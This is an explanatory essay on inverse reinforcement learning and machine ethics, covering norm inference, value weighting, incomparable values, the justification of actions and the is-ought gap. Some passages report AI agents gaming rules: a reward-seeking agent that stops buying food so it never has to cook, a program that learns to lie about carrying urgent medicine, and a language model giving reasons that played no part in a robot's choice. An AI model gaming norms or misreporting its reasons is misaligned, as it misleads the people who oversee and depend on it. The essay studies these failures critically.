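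Kasenberg and colleagues also applied norm inference to simulated demonstrators that followed no norms. In 50 trials, the demonstrators moved around a grid of 16 squares in pursuit of randomly chosen rewards. A machine that followed the inferred norms often collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The researchers present this as a strength, since the method can be useful even when its assumption that the demonstrator follows norms is false. The result also means that finding a rule that fits people's behavior doesn't show that anyone accepts it as a norm. Leila, for example, may cook every other evening because she has choir practice on the evenings in between.

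The method is also slow. The researchers did not show it recovering the consent rule and said it would need a long time to find such a complex rule. Although the program decides what to remember, someone must still list the events that a rule may mention.

Later work has made such methods more practical. *ILCL* (2025) learns temporal constraints from demonstrations, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) lets the learner ask questions. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with faulty records. Its program considers every record that differs from the observed one in at most k entries, and requires only that at least one fit the rule. If the flat's calendar wrongly shows Leila cooking twice in a row, the program can still learn that the flatmates take turns. In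 tests, it came closer to the true rules than earlier methods.

But the second entry may be correct. If Jonas was ill and Leila cooked for him, the program would treat her kindness as a recording error. The method also needs examples of both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so somebody has to judge which is which before the learning starts.

People often show what they find unacceptable by objecting to it. If Leila skips her turn because of choir practice and Jonas complains, his complaint shows that taking turns is more than a habit. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this kind of evidence. A language model controls a newcomer who runs errands in a simulated place such as a café, where the other characters follow a hidden norm. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. Some of the 50 norms depend on what a person has done earlier, such as one that requires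 people to visit a certain area before they sit down. The researchers made the norms arbitrary so that the models could not rely on what they had read about human customs.

After 200 steps, each model had to apply what it had learned in new situations. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best one finished its errands without breaking the norm 55.3 per cent of the time. The models could sometimes correct themselves after receiving a red cross, but they learned little from watching others, and extra training hardly changed this. Human newcomers get much of their information from watching others, and IRL gets all of it that way.

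A machine may follow a norm in a way that defeats the norm's purpose. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) combines a reward-seeking program with an adviser that reasons about explicit norms and their exceptions. The program can learn to game the norms, a problem he calls *norm avoidance*. Suppose Leila does not have to cook when there is no food in the flat. A machine in her place that loses points by cooking could learn to stop buying food so that it never has to cook.

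### Torn, indifferent or divided

A reward function can also hide the difference between caring about two things and caring about neither. Tom has promised to visit his grandmother in hospital every Friday at six. On 100 of those Fridays, he passes a stranger in trouble on the way, and he will miss visiting hours if he stops to help. He keeps the promise 50 times and stops to help 50 times, and he finds the choice painful every time.

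With β = 1, the inferred difference in reward between keeping the promise and helping is ln(50/50) = ln 1 = 0. Other people's choices can give the same result:

| Who made the 100 choices | Kept the promise | Helped the stranger | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, who is torn | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Rob, who cares about neither | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 people who would never break a promise and 50 who would never leave a stranger in trouble | 50 | 50 | 0 |

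A good assistant would treat these cases differently. It could do whatever is easiest for Rob. For Tom, it might call a breakdown service for the stranger or ask the hospital to extend visiting hours. In the third case, it would need to find out which kind of person it was working for. A machine that maximises the inferred reward has no reason to do any of this. If the petrol used in stopping lowers the reward by 0.1 points, the machine will drive past every stranger.

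The divided group is the easiest case to recognise. If the analyst records ten choices for each person, each member of that group will have made the same choice all ten times. Someone who was equally likely to go either way would do this only about once in 500 times. The group becomes hard to recognise when a method pools people's choices, as Oliveira and colleagues did with their group averages in the cooking game.

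Recording more context can also help. Tom may not be torn. He may help whenever the road is empty and keep his promise whenever somebody else could stop. If half of the Fridays were of each kind, the analyst would infer a difference of 0 only because she did not record who else was on the road.

The analyst could also observe people who have a third option. Suppose going straight home is worth 0 points to both men, and that Tom values each of his duties at 5 points while Rob values them at 0. Under Boltzmann rationality, Rob will go home one time in three, and Tom about one time in 300. So the analyst can use IRL to learn that Tom cares about his duties, provided she sees him turn down something he cares about less.

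Tom is harder to distinguish from someone choosing between two films she would enjoy equally. If she values each film at 5 points, her reward function has the same form as his. But she loses nothing that matters by missing one of them, while Tom lets somebody down whatever he does. The difference may show in what he does next, for example if he apologises to his grandmother or visits her on Saturday instead. To represent this, the analyst would have to add a state in which Tom owes someone an apology, which requires knowing in advance that such obligations exist.

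Tom may also hesitate at the roadside, while Rob decides at once. Most IRL methods ignore how long a choice takes, and using this evidence would require a behavioural model that links delay to conflict. Delay is an unreliable sign of conflict, because Tom might also hesitate if he couldn't see whether the stranger had already called for help. What Tom says about the choice would be the most direct evidence, but a program needs a normative assumption to interpret it, as it does with Bob's wish to stop smoking.

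Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, discuss a similar ambiguity in methods that combine moral theories. If half of a population judges actions by duties and half by consequences, these methods give each theory a weight of 0.5. The same weights can describe one person who is equally drawn to both. Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should depend on the circumstances.

Szabo and Modgil give the example of a small robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin on which many lives may depend. Its rule is to save people in immediate danger. Saving the insulin may have better consequences, but that depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot cannot predict reliably. Szabo and Modgil would therefore give consequences less weight when the robot considers saving the insulin.

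If the weights on two moral theories differ from one action to another, the combined score can favour one action even when both theories prefer the other. This has been proved for a wide class of methods. Suppose a theory of duty gives actions A and B scores of 1 and 0, and a theory of consequences gives them 10 and 9. With weights of 0.9 on duty and 0.1 on consequences, A's total is 1.9. With weights of 0.5 on each, B's total is 4.5, so B scores higher although both theories prefer A.

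Szabo and Modgil take this to show that context matters, but it could equally be a reason to reject weights of this kind. If the robot distrusts its forecast, it would make more sense to consider a wider range of outcomes possible than to give the forecast less weight. Either way, people's choices in simplified dilemmas give little guidance on how the weights should change, and Szabo and Modgil suggest collecting richer evidence through structured dialogue.

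### Valuing one thing for the sake of another

People also value many things because of what those things lead to. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that this structure makes human values much easier to predict than researchers tend to assume. He says that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health, rather than from watching how he behaves around scorpions.

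A utility function cannot support this inference, because it only specifies how much a person values each outcome. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A utility function can represent that she values being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that she values being vaccinated *because* she values not having flu.

He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

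Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person for its own sake. Each impact is how much the person believes the outcome changes the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$. Suppose flu is worth −100 points to Miriam and she thinks vaccination lowers her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Vaccination is worth nothing to her for its own sake, so its value is −5 − (−20) = 15 points.

An IRL program given data on Miriam's visit to the clinic might assign a reward of 15 to being vaccinated. It would correctly predict that she will go again next year. But if a new strain made the vaccine useless, its value to her would fall to 0, and the program would still book the appointment. It also could not infer that she would rather not sit next to a colleague with flu.

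This objection is strong against representing values as a list of scores for outcomes, but weaker against IRL as a whole. An MDP contains transition probabilities as well as rewards, and a program can use them to work out that vaccination is valuable only because flu is bad. De Font-Reaulx himself says reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this. So IRL can represent why Miriam wants the vaccine, but her visit to the clinic does not reveal the reason, just as Priya's hospital visits did not show whether she went out of love or duty.

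The program needs to know what Miriam believes about the vaccine, but most IRL methods assume that people know the true probabilities. If her beliefs are false, someone also has to decide whether an assistant should give her what she wants now or what she would want if she knew better, a question that de Font-Reaulx leaves open.

The other difficulty is that something valued for the sake of something else is not always a means to it. Tom keeps his promise for the sake of his relationship with his grandmother. Keeping it may strengthen the relationship, but it is also part of what being a good grandson means to him. De Font-Reaulx's formula counts only the effects, so it would assign no value to keeping the promise on the last Friday of her life if nobody would ever know he had broken it.

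### Learning several values and their weights

De Font-Reaulx did not test his proposal. Other researchers have built systems that keep several reward functions separate instead of merging them from the start. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), which grew out of Peschl's master's thesis, *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (2021), first uses AIRL, the adversarial form of IRL, to learn a separate reward function from each demonstrator. It then shows one person pairs of behaviours, and the person chooses the better one in each pair. The program uses these choices to estimate how much weight each reward function should get, and it selects the pairs whose answers will be most informative about the weights.

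In one experiment, a simulated robot had 75 steps to lead six lost people to safety and fight a fire. The researchers wrote the reward for fighting the fire by hand, and the program learned the reward for helping people from 50 demonstrations. After 25 questions, the robot saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. A robot trained by the standard method, which learns a single reward from comparisons, saved about as many people (5.62) but scored only 12.3 on the fire, even after 1,000 questions. The comparison is not quite even, because the standard method had no demonstrations and could not use the handwritten reward.

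In a second experiment, a robot delivered parcels in a place with people to help, tiles to clean and vases to avoid. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The robot learned to divide its time in roughly whatever proportions the researchers asked for.

The researchers then used only the two learned reward functions and always chose the behaviour that broke more vases, but the robot still learned to break fewer. The weights can't be negative, so if both reward functions penalise broken vases, every weighted sum of them does too. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious users, but note that it works only if all the demonstrators behave safely. By the same reasoning, if all the demonstrators share a fault, a better judge's answers couldn't remove it.

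The demonstrators and the judge were all computer programs, and the results were much less accurate when the judge answered one question in ten at random. The method also relies on the person who answers the questions to resolve the moral conflict. It learns whichever compromise that person prefers, even a callous one.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name the values in advance. They give a program pairs of action sequences, each pair labeled with a number for how much better one sequence serves a particular value than the other. The program learns a reward function for each value from these comparisons, then uses maximum entropy IRL to infer from an agent's behavior how much weight the agent gives each value.

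In the firefighting simulation, the values were professionalism (good and safe practice) and "proximity" (saving as many people as possible at any risk). The program learned each value from 10,000 comparisons. It then inferred the weights that six simulated firefighters gave to the two values, with errors of at most 0.002.

The route-choice simulation used 714 stretches of road in Shanghai. The program's routes matched those of the simulated drivers exactly, but the weights did not:

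| Value | Driver's true weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.15 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.45 |

This driver did not care about sustainability at all. The program inferred that he did because fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry looks much like one who wants to protect the environment. Naming the values makes the result easier to read, but a reader who trusted these weights would credit the driver with a concern he did not have.

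The system also assumes that everybody means the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails. Fairness means an equal share of the work to some people and a balance of give and take to others. They also describe their list of values as "flat", because it cannot represent one value serving another. So neither their system nor MORAL captures the structure that de Font-Reaulx describes.

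### Values that resist comparison

Both systems end by combining the values in a weighted sum, so a gain in one value can always make up for a loss in another. If helping a person is worth 1 point to the delivery robot and delivering a parcel is worth 0.3, the robot will leave someone without help in order to deliver four parcels. Many people think that some duties can't be outweighed in this way, and that no number of parcels would justify leaving the person without help.

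A large enough weight can hide the problem by imitating a strict priority, but the imitation can fail when conditions change. If the robot can never deliver more than 12 parcels at a time, a weight of 4 on helping will always put people first. But if it later moves to a bigger warehouse and can deliver 14, the parcels will be worth 4.2 points and the robot will drive past the person.

A weight also means nothing without a unit of measurement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the traveller takes the motorway. If the analyst measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double. With the same weights, the totals would be −9.2 and −9.6, and the traveller would take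 the city route. Loyalty and mercy have no standard units comparable to seconds or litres.

Weighted sums also rule out some compromises. Suppose an aid agency can give one of two villages supplies worth 10 points and the other nothing, or give each village supplies worth 4 points, because dividing the supplies wastes some of them. If the weights on the villages add up to 1, the shared plan scores 4 and at least one of the other plans scores 5 or more, so no weights make sharing the best plan. If the agency shared its supplies anyway, an IRL program that used such a sum would have to treat that choice as a mistake. Tossing a coin would give each village 5 points on average, but one would still get nothing. The program's designer could add a reward for equality, but only if she already suspected that the agency cared about it.

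The most basic assumption behind a single reward function is that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Suppose Hanna has to choose between training as a nurse and training as a violinist, and can't say that either is better. If they were equally good, a small scholarship for the violin course should make it the better option. But she is still undecided when offered the scholarship, which suggests that the two weren't equally good either.

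Suppose 100 people like Hanna made each of the following choices:

| Choice | Result | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing or violin | 50 to 50 | 0 |
| Violin with a scholarship or violin without | 95 to 5 | 2.94 |
| Nursing or violin with a scholarship | 50 to 50 | 0 |

No single set of scores fits all three rows. The first two rows imply that the violin with a scholarship is worth 2.94 points more than nursing, so 95 people in 100 should choose it over nursing, but only 50 do. An IRL program would fit intermediate scores and treat the remaining mismatch as noise.

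A defender of IRL could reply that these people may simply be unsure which career would suit them, and that someone who is very unsure might not change her mind for a small scholarship. This may well be true of many real choices. But if people were only unsure, more information should settle the question, and some people who know both careers well still can't rank them. The defender could also point out, correctly, that Hanna has to choose in the end, but her choice would not show that she thought that career was better.

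A program could represent Hanna's position by keeping the values separate. The violin with a scholarship is at least as good as the violin without one in every respect, so the program can rank them. Nursing is better than either in some respects and worse in others, so the program can leave it unranked. MORAL has this information before anyone gives it weights. A careers adviser could explain what each course offers and leave the decision to Hanna, but a rescue robot with room for one more person has to decide whom to take.

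## Reasons, intentions and the ability to justify an action

Arnold and colleagues argue that an ethical machine has to be able to explain why it acted as it did, and they name four elements of ethical appraisal: intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals. If a rescue robot has room for only one more person and leaves another behind, the family of the person left behind will want to know why. Hearing that the reward for taking the other passenger was 0.2 points higher would tell them little, even if the robot had chosen well.

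### The four elements of ethical appraisal

Arnold and colleagues give the example of a person who turns the valve on a fire hydrant. Suppose she is trying to put out a house fire. They argue that her intention is more than a private mental event that comes before the act, because other people use it to interpret what she is doing while she does it. Neighbours who know what she intends can keep children away from the jet or help with the hose. Her intention also affects how they judge the results. If the water floods a cellar, they will call it an accident, unless she opened the valve to spite the cellar's owner.

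IRL handles intentions better than this criticism suggests, because it is designed to infer what someone is aiming at. Abbeel and Ng's program distinguished a driver who tried to hit cars from one who ignored them. But it needed a record of past driving, whereas the neighbours need to know what the woman intends now, and she can tell them.

She may have several reasons for turning the valve. She wants water to come out so that she can put out the fire, and she wants to put out the fire to save the house or keep people safe. If she only cares about keeping people safe, she can stop once a neighbour tells her that everyone has left the building. An MDP can represent these means and ends, but as with Miriam's flu vaccination, watching the act rarely shows which of them matters to the person.

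Arnold and colleagues distinguish *norms* from both ironclad rules and utilities. Some norms resemble taboos, where all that matters is not breaking them. Others are aspirations that people can fulfil to different degrees. Kindness to children, for example, ranges from helping a child who has fallen over in the street to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. Norms can also conflict, as when someone opens a hydrant to cool children in a heatwave despite drought restrictions on water use.

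A reward function can easily represent degrees of kindness, but it doesn't mark where duty ends. Suppose helping the fallen child is worth 1 point and housing the families is worth 500. If a woman could do either but only helps the child, an IRL program must infer that she made a mistake or that she values her free time at more than 499 points. Most people would say that she did her duty, and that housing the families would have been admirable but optional.

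A machine with a reward function is well equipped to answer *counterfactual* questions, which ask what an agent would have done if things had been different. For example, it can work out what it would have done if there had been no fire by removing the fire from its model and recalculating the best action. Its answers about itself would be more reliable than many people's answers about themselves, but its answers about the people it learned from might be wrong, because reward functions that fit the same behaviour can imply different actions in new circumstances.

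### Holding a machine to account

Arnold and colleagues are mainly concerned with accountability. A machine that acts among people should be able to explain its actions, and people should be able to correct it when it goes wrong. They imagine asking a machine why it is standing in line. It could describe how it learned to queue, give its reason (it wants a ticket) or state the norm (people take turns in order of arrival). The norm is the useful answer for someone who suspects the machine of pushing in, while someone deciding whether to join the queue needs to know about the tickets. Tracking people's preferences does not by itself provide any of these answers.

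Behaviour alone may not show that two people are following the same norm. One visitor who sees a patient in pain calls a nurse, while another rushes over and holds the patient's hand. Arnold and colleagues point out that an observer could take these for contradictory behaviours, although both fulfil the norm of attending to someone in pain.

Suppose a program observes 100 visitors, of whom 54 call a nurse, 36 hold the patient's hand and 10 walk on. If its features are "called a nurse" and "held a hand", Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 gives them weights of ln(54/10) = 1.69 and ln(36/10) = 1.28. If its only feature is "attended to the patient", which covers both actions, the weight is ln 4.5 = 1.50. The first version would assign no value to fetching the patient's daughter from the corridor, because no visitor did that. The second could count this as attending to the patient, but only because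 its designer had already described the behaviour in terms of the norm.

The ability to correct a machine matters most when it has learned from bad examples. Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shopper who wants a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the shopper. Buying it is worth 30 points. Stealing it is worth 60 points minus a penalty of 100 if the shopper gets caught, so stealing scores higher than buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 30 per cent. An IRL program that learns from such shoppers will learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues accept that any method that learns by observation has this problem, but they argue that IRL is too opaque for anyone to correct the fault easily, for instance by talking to the machine.

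The charge of opacity is only partly fair. If the reward function has a few named features, an engineer can see that leaving without paying carries no penalty of its own and add one. A penalty of more than about 30 points would make buying the better choice even if thieves never got caught. Wiliński and colleagues similarly inspected their chatbot's reward function and found that it favoured long answers. The charge is stronger against a reward function stored in a large neural network. Even a readable list of weights is more useful to the engineer than to a shopkeeper who wants to stop the machine at the door.

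A defender could also reply that giving reasons is itself behaviour, since a program can observe people explaining themselves, objecting and apologising. But a program using IRL infers the goal behind an action and then finds its own way to reach that goal, which is risky when the action is an explanation. Suppose hospital porters go to the front of the queue for the lift when they are carrying urgent medicine, and say so. A program might infer that they value getting upstairs quickly, and could then learn to say it was carrying urgent medicine when it was carrying clean sheets.

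The designer could prevent this by adding a feature for honesty. Porters who carry sheets and wait their turn when they could lie would give the program evidence that they value honesty. The machine would then report its load truthfully, but to give a true account of its reasons it would also need some way to check its explanation against whatever produced its action.

### Is a weight on a feature a reason?

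The most promising way to put reasons into IRL is to treat features as reasons and their weights as the strength of those reasons. On this view, the visitor's reason for stopping is that the patient is in pain. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, provide a way to test this idea. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what notions such as "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across ethics, law, self-interest and other domains.

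Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish overall verdicts from the considerations that contribute to them. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but on the way you see a child drowning. Overall, it is right to save the child. Your promise is outweighed but is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why you feel you should apologise afterwards.

They see two problems with treating a reward as a reason. An action usually has several reasons for and against it, while an MDP gives it a single reward. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, so they should be more than numbers that can always be added up. Named features largely solve the first problem, because the machine can list the separate terms before it adds them, but the second problem remains. If your friend releases you from your promise, the promise stops being a reason at all, but a weighted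 sum would still include it unless the designer had defined the feature as "a promise from which nobody has released me".

Knoks and Slavkovik cite the philosopher Daniel Whiting, who says that reasons explain actions, justify them and guide people in choosing them. A weight can guide a machine and help explain what the machine did, but it is more doubtful that a weight can justify the action.

In the lost-wallet example, the weights for returning a wallet and for being seen came from the same calculation, yet hardly anyone would say that a witness's presence justifies returning a wallet. Knoks and Slavkovik make a similar point about donating to Doctors Without Borders. Two people may make the same donation, one because people are dying and the other to look good, but only the first gives for the right reason.

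A weight begins as a summary of choices. It can become the strength of a reason if somebody examines the feature and decides that it ought to count. The wallet analyst could do this by deleting the weight for being seen and keeping the other, but she couldn't determine from her 200 observations which one to delete.

In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that shows how easily people can skip this step. They used IRL to teach a program to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for eating a frightened one. From demonstrations, the program learned a weight of −0.97 for eating ghosts. At each moment, a controller chose between the policy based on these demonstrations and a second policy that pursued the highest score. The researchers described this as teaching ethical values.

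Knoks and Slavkovik object that the reward function learned from the demonstrations also gives positive weights to eating dots and clearing the board. It therefore mixes the game's aims with the intended moral penalty, and they see no principled basis for calling either the reward function or the resulting behaviour moral. The weight of −0.97 would be the same whether the demonstrators spared the ghosts out of mercy or because they found chasing them dull.

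### Teaching a machine reasons directly

If a machine can't identify people's reasons from their behaviour, people could supply them. Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a machine stores norms as explicit logical statements and maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In their example, a grid of nine squares contains two goals, and the machine goes to the farther one because the nearer one is forbidden. People could teach such norms in ordinary language, and the machine could cite them when someone blamed it.

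This makes the machine easier to correct, but it doesn't address the researchers' own complaint that an IRL learner would not know why to do something. In the example, going to the nearer goal is immoral "for some reason" that they never specify. The machine could report that a norm forbids the square, but not why going there is wrong.

In Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a simulated robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. It might bump into people and push them into the water, where they may drown. The robot starts with no moral rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which obligation it violated and which fact gave rise to that obligation.

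For example, if the robot carries on with its delivery while somebody is drowning, the judge replies that it ought to have attempted a rescue because there was a person in the water. The robot stores this as a default rule, which applies unless a more important rule overrides it:

$$\text{person in the water} \rightarrow \text{rescue them}$$

The agent also learns, in the same way, that a person being on the bridge is a reason not to push them off. If the two obligations conflict and the agent has not learned which matters more, it chooses between them at random. If the judge objects, the agent ranks the rule it should have followed above the one it did follow.

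The robot's reasons then determine what it does. When an obligation requires it to avoid something, a filter removes the actions that risk violating that obligation, and the robot chooses the best remaining action for its delivery. When it has to achieve something, such as a rescue, it suspends the delivery and follows a separately trained policy. The robot learns to carry out a rescue efficiently through reinforcement learning, but whether rescuing takes priority over not pushing depends on the ranking of reasons, not on a sum of rewards.

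In the first tests, the robot learned both reasons from feedback and acted on them. The judge that gave the feedback was a program with fixed rules, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not that real people would give consistent feedback. The designer also had to specify in advance which facts the robot could recognise as morally relevant.

The judge in these tests taught the robot to put rescue first, even if it might knock someone off the bridge on the way. Many people would think it wrong to push one person into dangerous water to reach another. But because the robot's ranking is explicit, they can see what they disagree with. The family of the person on the bridge could challenge the ranking, but they could hardly challenge a difference of 0.2 points.

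Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish two questions that such a family might ask. The first is why it was right, overall, to save the drowning person, and "because that person was in mortal danger" is a good answer. The second is why mortal danger is a reason at all, and answering it requires a moral theory, perhaps about bad consequences or respect for human dignity. Dargasz's robot can answer only the first question. This limit is deliberate, because philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, while people with different theories can often agree on the reasons.

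Most people could not answer the second question well either, but Knoks and Slavkovik think we reasonably expect more of machines. If a person serves us a vegan lunch and says that it seemed the right thing to do, we may accept that, but we would be less ready to accept the same answer from a machine. They find "it maximized the reward" uninformative as a justification.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine built to follow a particular moral theory would not thereby be making moral judgements, even if its behaviour was moral by that theory's standards. A person can understand what a theory recommends and still ask whether it is right.

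### Practical wisdom

The robot's fixed ranking also neglects consequences and probabilities, a weakness Dargasz discusses. It puts rescue first whether the person on the bridge is almost certain to fall or almost certain to be safe. Knoks and Slavkovik similarly criticize a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function but always ranks the values in the same order. Most philosophers think the relative importance of two reasons can change with the circumstances. The logical framework behind Dargasz's robot allows some reasons to change the ranking of others, but the robot doesn't use this option.

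Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, two scholars of technology ethics, think there is a more basic problem than the ranking. In *Moral machines* (2020), they argue that research on value alignment relies on concepts that suit computers, such as utility functions, system goals and agents' preferences, and that these concepts have no ethical significance in themselves. A torturer also has goals and preferences, which a utility function could represent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists the idea that rational agents maximise expected utility among the assumptions behind IRL and similar methods.

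Wallach and Vallor conclude that highly capable machines will be safe and beneficial only if they embody something like virtue or moral character. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Council (2022), Vallor says that people develop virtue through practices such as moral attention, reflective self-examination and prudential judgement.

Vallor also says that what people repeatedly do shows who they are, whatever they say about their intentions. This favours IRL, which learns from a record of repeated conduct. But the virtues include the judgement to depart from a habit when the situation requires it, and this is harder to learn from such a record.

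Aristotle called this judgement *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, explain it by comparing a wise adult with a nice teenager. Both want to do the right thing, and good habits are enough for both in routine situations. The adult also knows when to break a rule and what to do instead.

A receptionist at a women's refuge might answer callers truthfully 97 times in 100 and lie the other three times, when a violent husband asks whether his wife is there. If the caller's identity is not among the features, an IRL program with β = 1 infers a reward advantage of ln(97/3) = 3.48 for telling the truth and treats the three lies as mistakes. A machine that maximises this reward will tell the husband that his wife is there. In the lost-wallet example, treating exceptions as mistakes made the machine more honest than the people it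 learned from, but here it removes the receptionist's best decisions.

Groff and Symons argue that no machine could have practical wisdom, because no rule or generalisation from examples captures it. They allow that a machine might reach the level of the nice teenager. Their argument openly depends on a contested metaphysical view, that some powers cannot be reduced to regular sequences of events. A reader who thinks human judgement comes from brain processes that follow regular laws has little reason to accept the conclusion.

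They also claim, more practically, that machine learning systems cannot weigh competing principles in a non-arbitrary way. They cite Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot from DeepMind that followed 19 rules but could not decide between them when they conflicted. This evidence is out of date, because current language models can discuss whether honesty or kindness matters more in a particular case, reach a decision and explain it.

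### What language models have changed

In December 2022, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a similar doubt about IRL in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people which of its attempts looked best, and the writer Brian Christian had suggested that machines might one day learn kindness the same way. Mitchell thought this underestimated the difficulty, since even truthfulness has countless exceptions, such as protecting someone's privacy or safety. She argued that machines would first have to grasp humanlike concepts, which she considered the most important open problem in AI.

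That objection was reasonable in 2022, when language models often failed to distinguish truth from falsehood, but it is much weaker now. A current model can recognise the danger from a transcript of the husband's call and explain why the receptionist should not answer truthfully. A designer could use its assessment as a feature instead of listing every exception in advance.

The models learned these concepts mostly from text, though, and not through IRL. In text, people argue, make excuses and criticise one another as well as describing what they do. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, connects this with a proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks that machines should learn morality as children do, by watching how others act and respond. Language models already have a vast written record of such responses, which includes reasons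 that a list of returned wallets leaves out.

Because language models can produce reasons so easily, it has become more important to check whether those reasons affected the decision. Suppose an engineer connects a language model to the rescue robot. The reward function chooses the passenger, and the model writes the family a letter explaining the choice by the other person's injuries. The letter might be persuasive even if injuries played no part in the choice. The engineer could test this by running the decision again with the injuries removed. If the robot still chooses the same passenger in every such case, the letter did not give the robot's reason. Dargasz's robot is easier to check because the rules it would cite are the ones that select its actions.

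People don't always meet this standard themselves. In the conversation with Vallor, Wallach remarks that a well-honed argument is often just a rationalisation of what somebody is already doing. But other people can question the argument and notice when it doesn't match the person's conduct.

Even a machine that gave its true reasons might have learned bad ones. Symons points out that developers make moral decisions when they choose the text a model learns from. He adds that machine learning tends to stay close to consensus, while mature moral judgement includes the ability to criticise it. He concludes that a machine needs teachers who can criticise their own community's norms. He also quotes Wallach and Vallor's warning that observing people may reveal their preferences but "will not indicate what is right, good, just, or appropriate".

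## From what people do to what they ought to do

Suppose an analyst knew exactly what everyone in a small town wanted, how strongly they wanted it and why. If most residents wanted the council to refuse permission for a night shelter, she would know, and she could predict the result of a vote to within a few ballots. Two councillors could accept all her findings and still disagree about whether the council ought to refuse.

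### The is-ought gap

Philosophers call this the *is-ought gap*. In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morals kept moving from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) applies this complaint to machines that learn values by observation. It uses a modern version by the philosopher Daniel Singer, which holds that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. A normative statement, such as "lying is unethical", guides action, while "many people find deception unethical" is descriptive because it only reports an opinion.

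Their example of the mistake has one premise, that few people tell the truth, and concludes that not telling the truth is ethical. The conclusion might be true or false, but the premise gives no support to it. They state the general rule as

$$N_c \wedge G_c \rightarrow N_p$$

If a conclusion is normative and its premises fully ground it, then at least one premise is normative. The grounding condition excludes arguments that merely attach a moral claim with "or". For example, "few people tell the truth" implies "some people don't tell the truth or deception is ethical", because "A or B" is true whenever A is. The conclusion contains a moral claim, but the premise supports only the first half.

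The output of an IRL program, such as "returning a wallet is worth 1.39 points to these people," describes the people studied, as an opinion poll does. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem concerns the earlier step of inferring what people want from what they do. Even if someone solved that problem completely, the is-ought gap would remain.

One way to close the gap is to add a moral premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they think the premise is bad. Most people cheat a little, so a machine with their values would cheat too. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in one another.

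These are good objections to that premise, but not to IRL itself. Any method of building an ethical machine, including the one Kim and colleagues propose, needs a moral premise. The gap between what people do and what they ought to do shows only that observation cannot supply that premise.

### A shop where stealing pays

In ShopWorld, a simulation by Arnold and colleagues, a shopper steals a trinket when the risk is low enough. The example shows what can happen if we assume that a machine should want whatever people seem to want. Buying is worth 30 points to her and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the chance that the shop catches her, so she steals if p is below 0.3. That threshold depends on details that have little to do with ethics. In the simulation, she enjoys the trinket even if the shop catches her. If the shop took it back, stealing would be worth 60 − 160p, and she would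 steal only if p was below about 0.19. If the trinket cost 70 dollars, buying would never be worthwhile, and she would steal whenever p was below 0.6.

Real shoppers usually have scruples, so suppose that every shopper also dislikes stealing by 10 points. Stealing is now worth 50 − 100p, which is better than buying if p is below 0.2. An analyst who watches them in shops with different levels of security sees them switch from stealing to buying at p = 0.2 and infers the 10 points. A machine that adopts this reward function will steal from a shop that catches one thief in ten, because stealing there is worth 40 points and buying is worth 30. The analyst has correctly measured how much people mind stealing, but her measurement does not show how much they ought to mind it.

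### Why better examples are not enough

Showing the machine better people requires a standard for choosing them. Johnson and Kuipers built a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues think that the jostling crowds of New York would have taught it to be a "demon wheelchair". The wheelchair's good behavior depended on someone choosing polite pedestrians, and the standard of politeness behind that choice did not come from its data.

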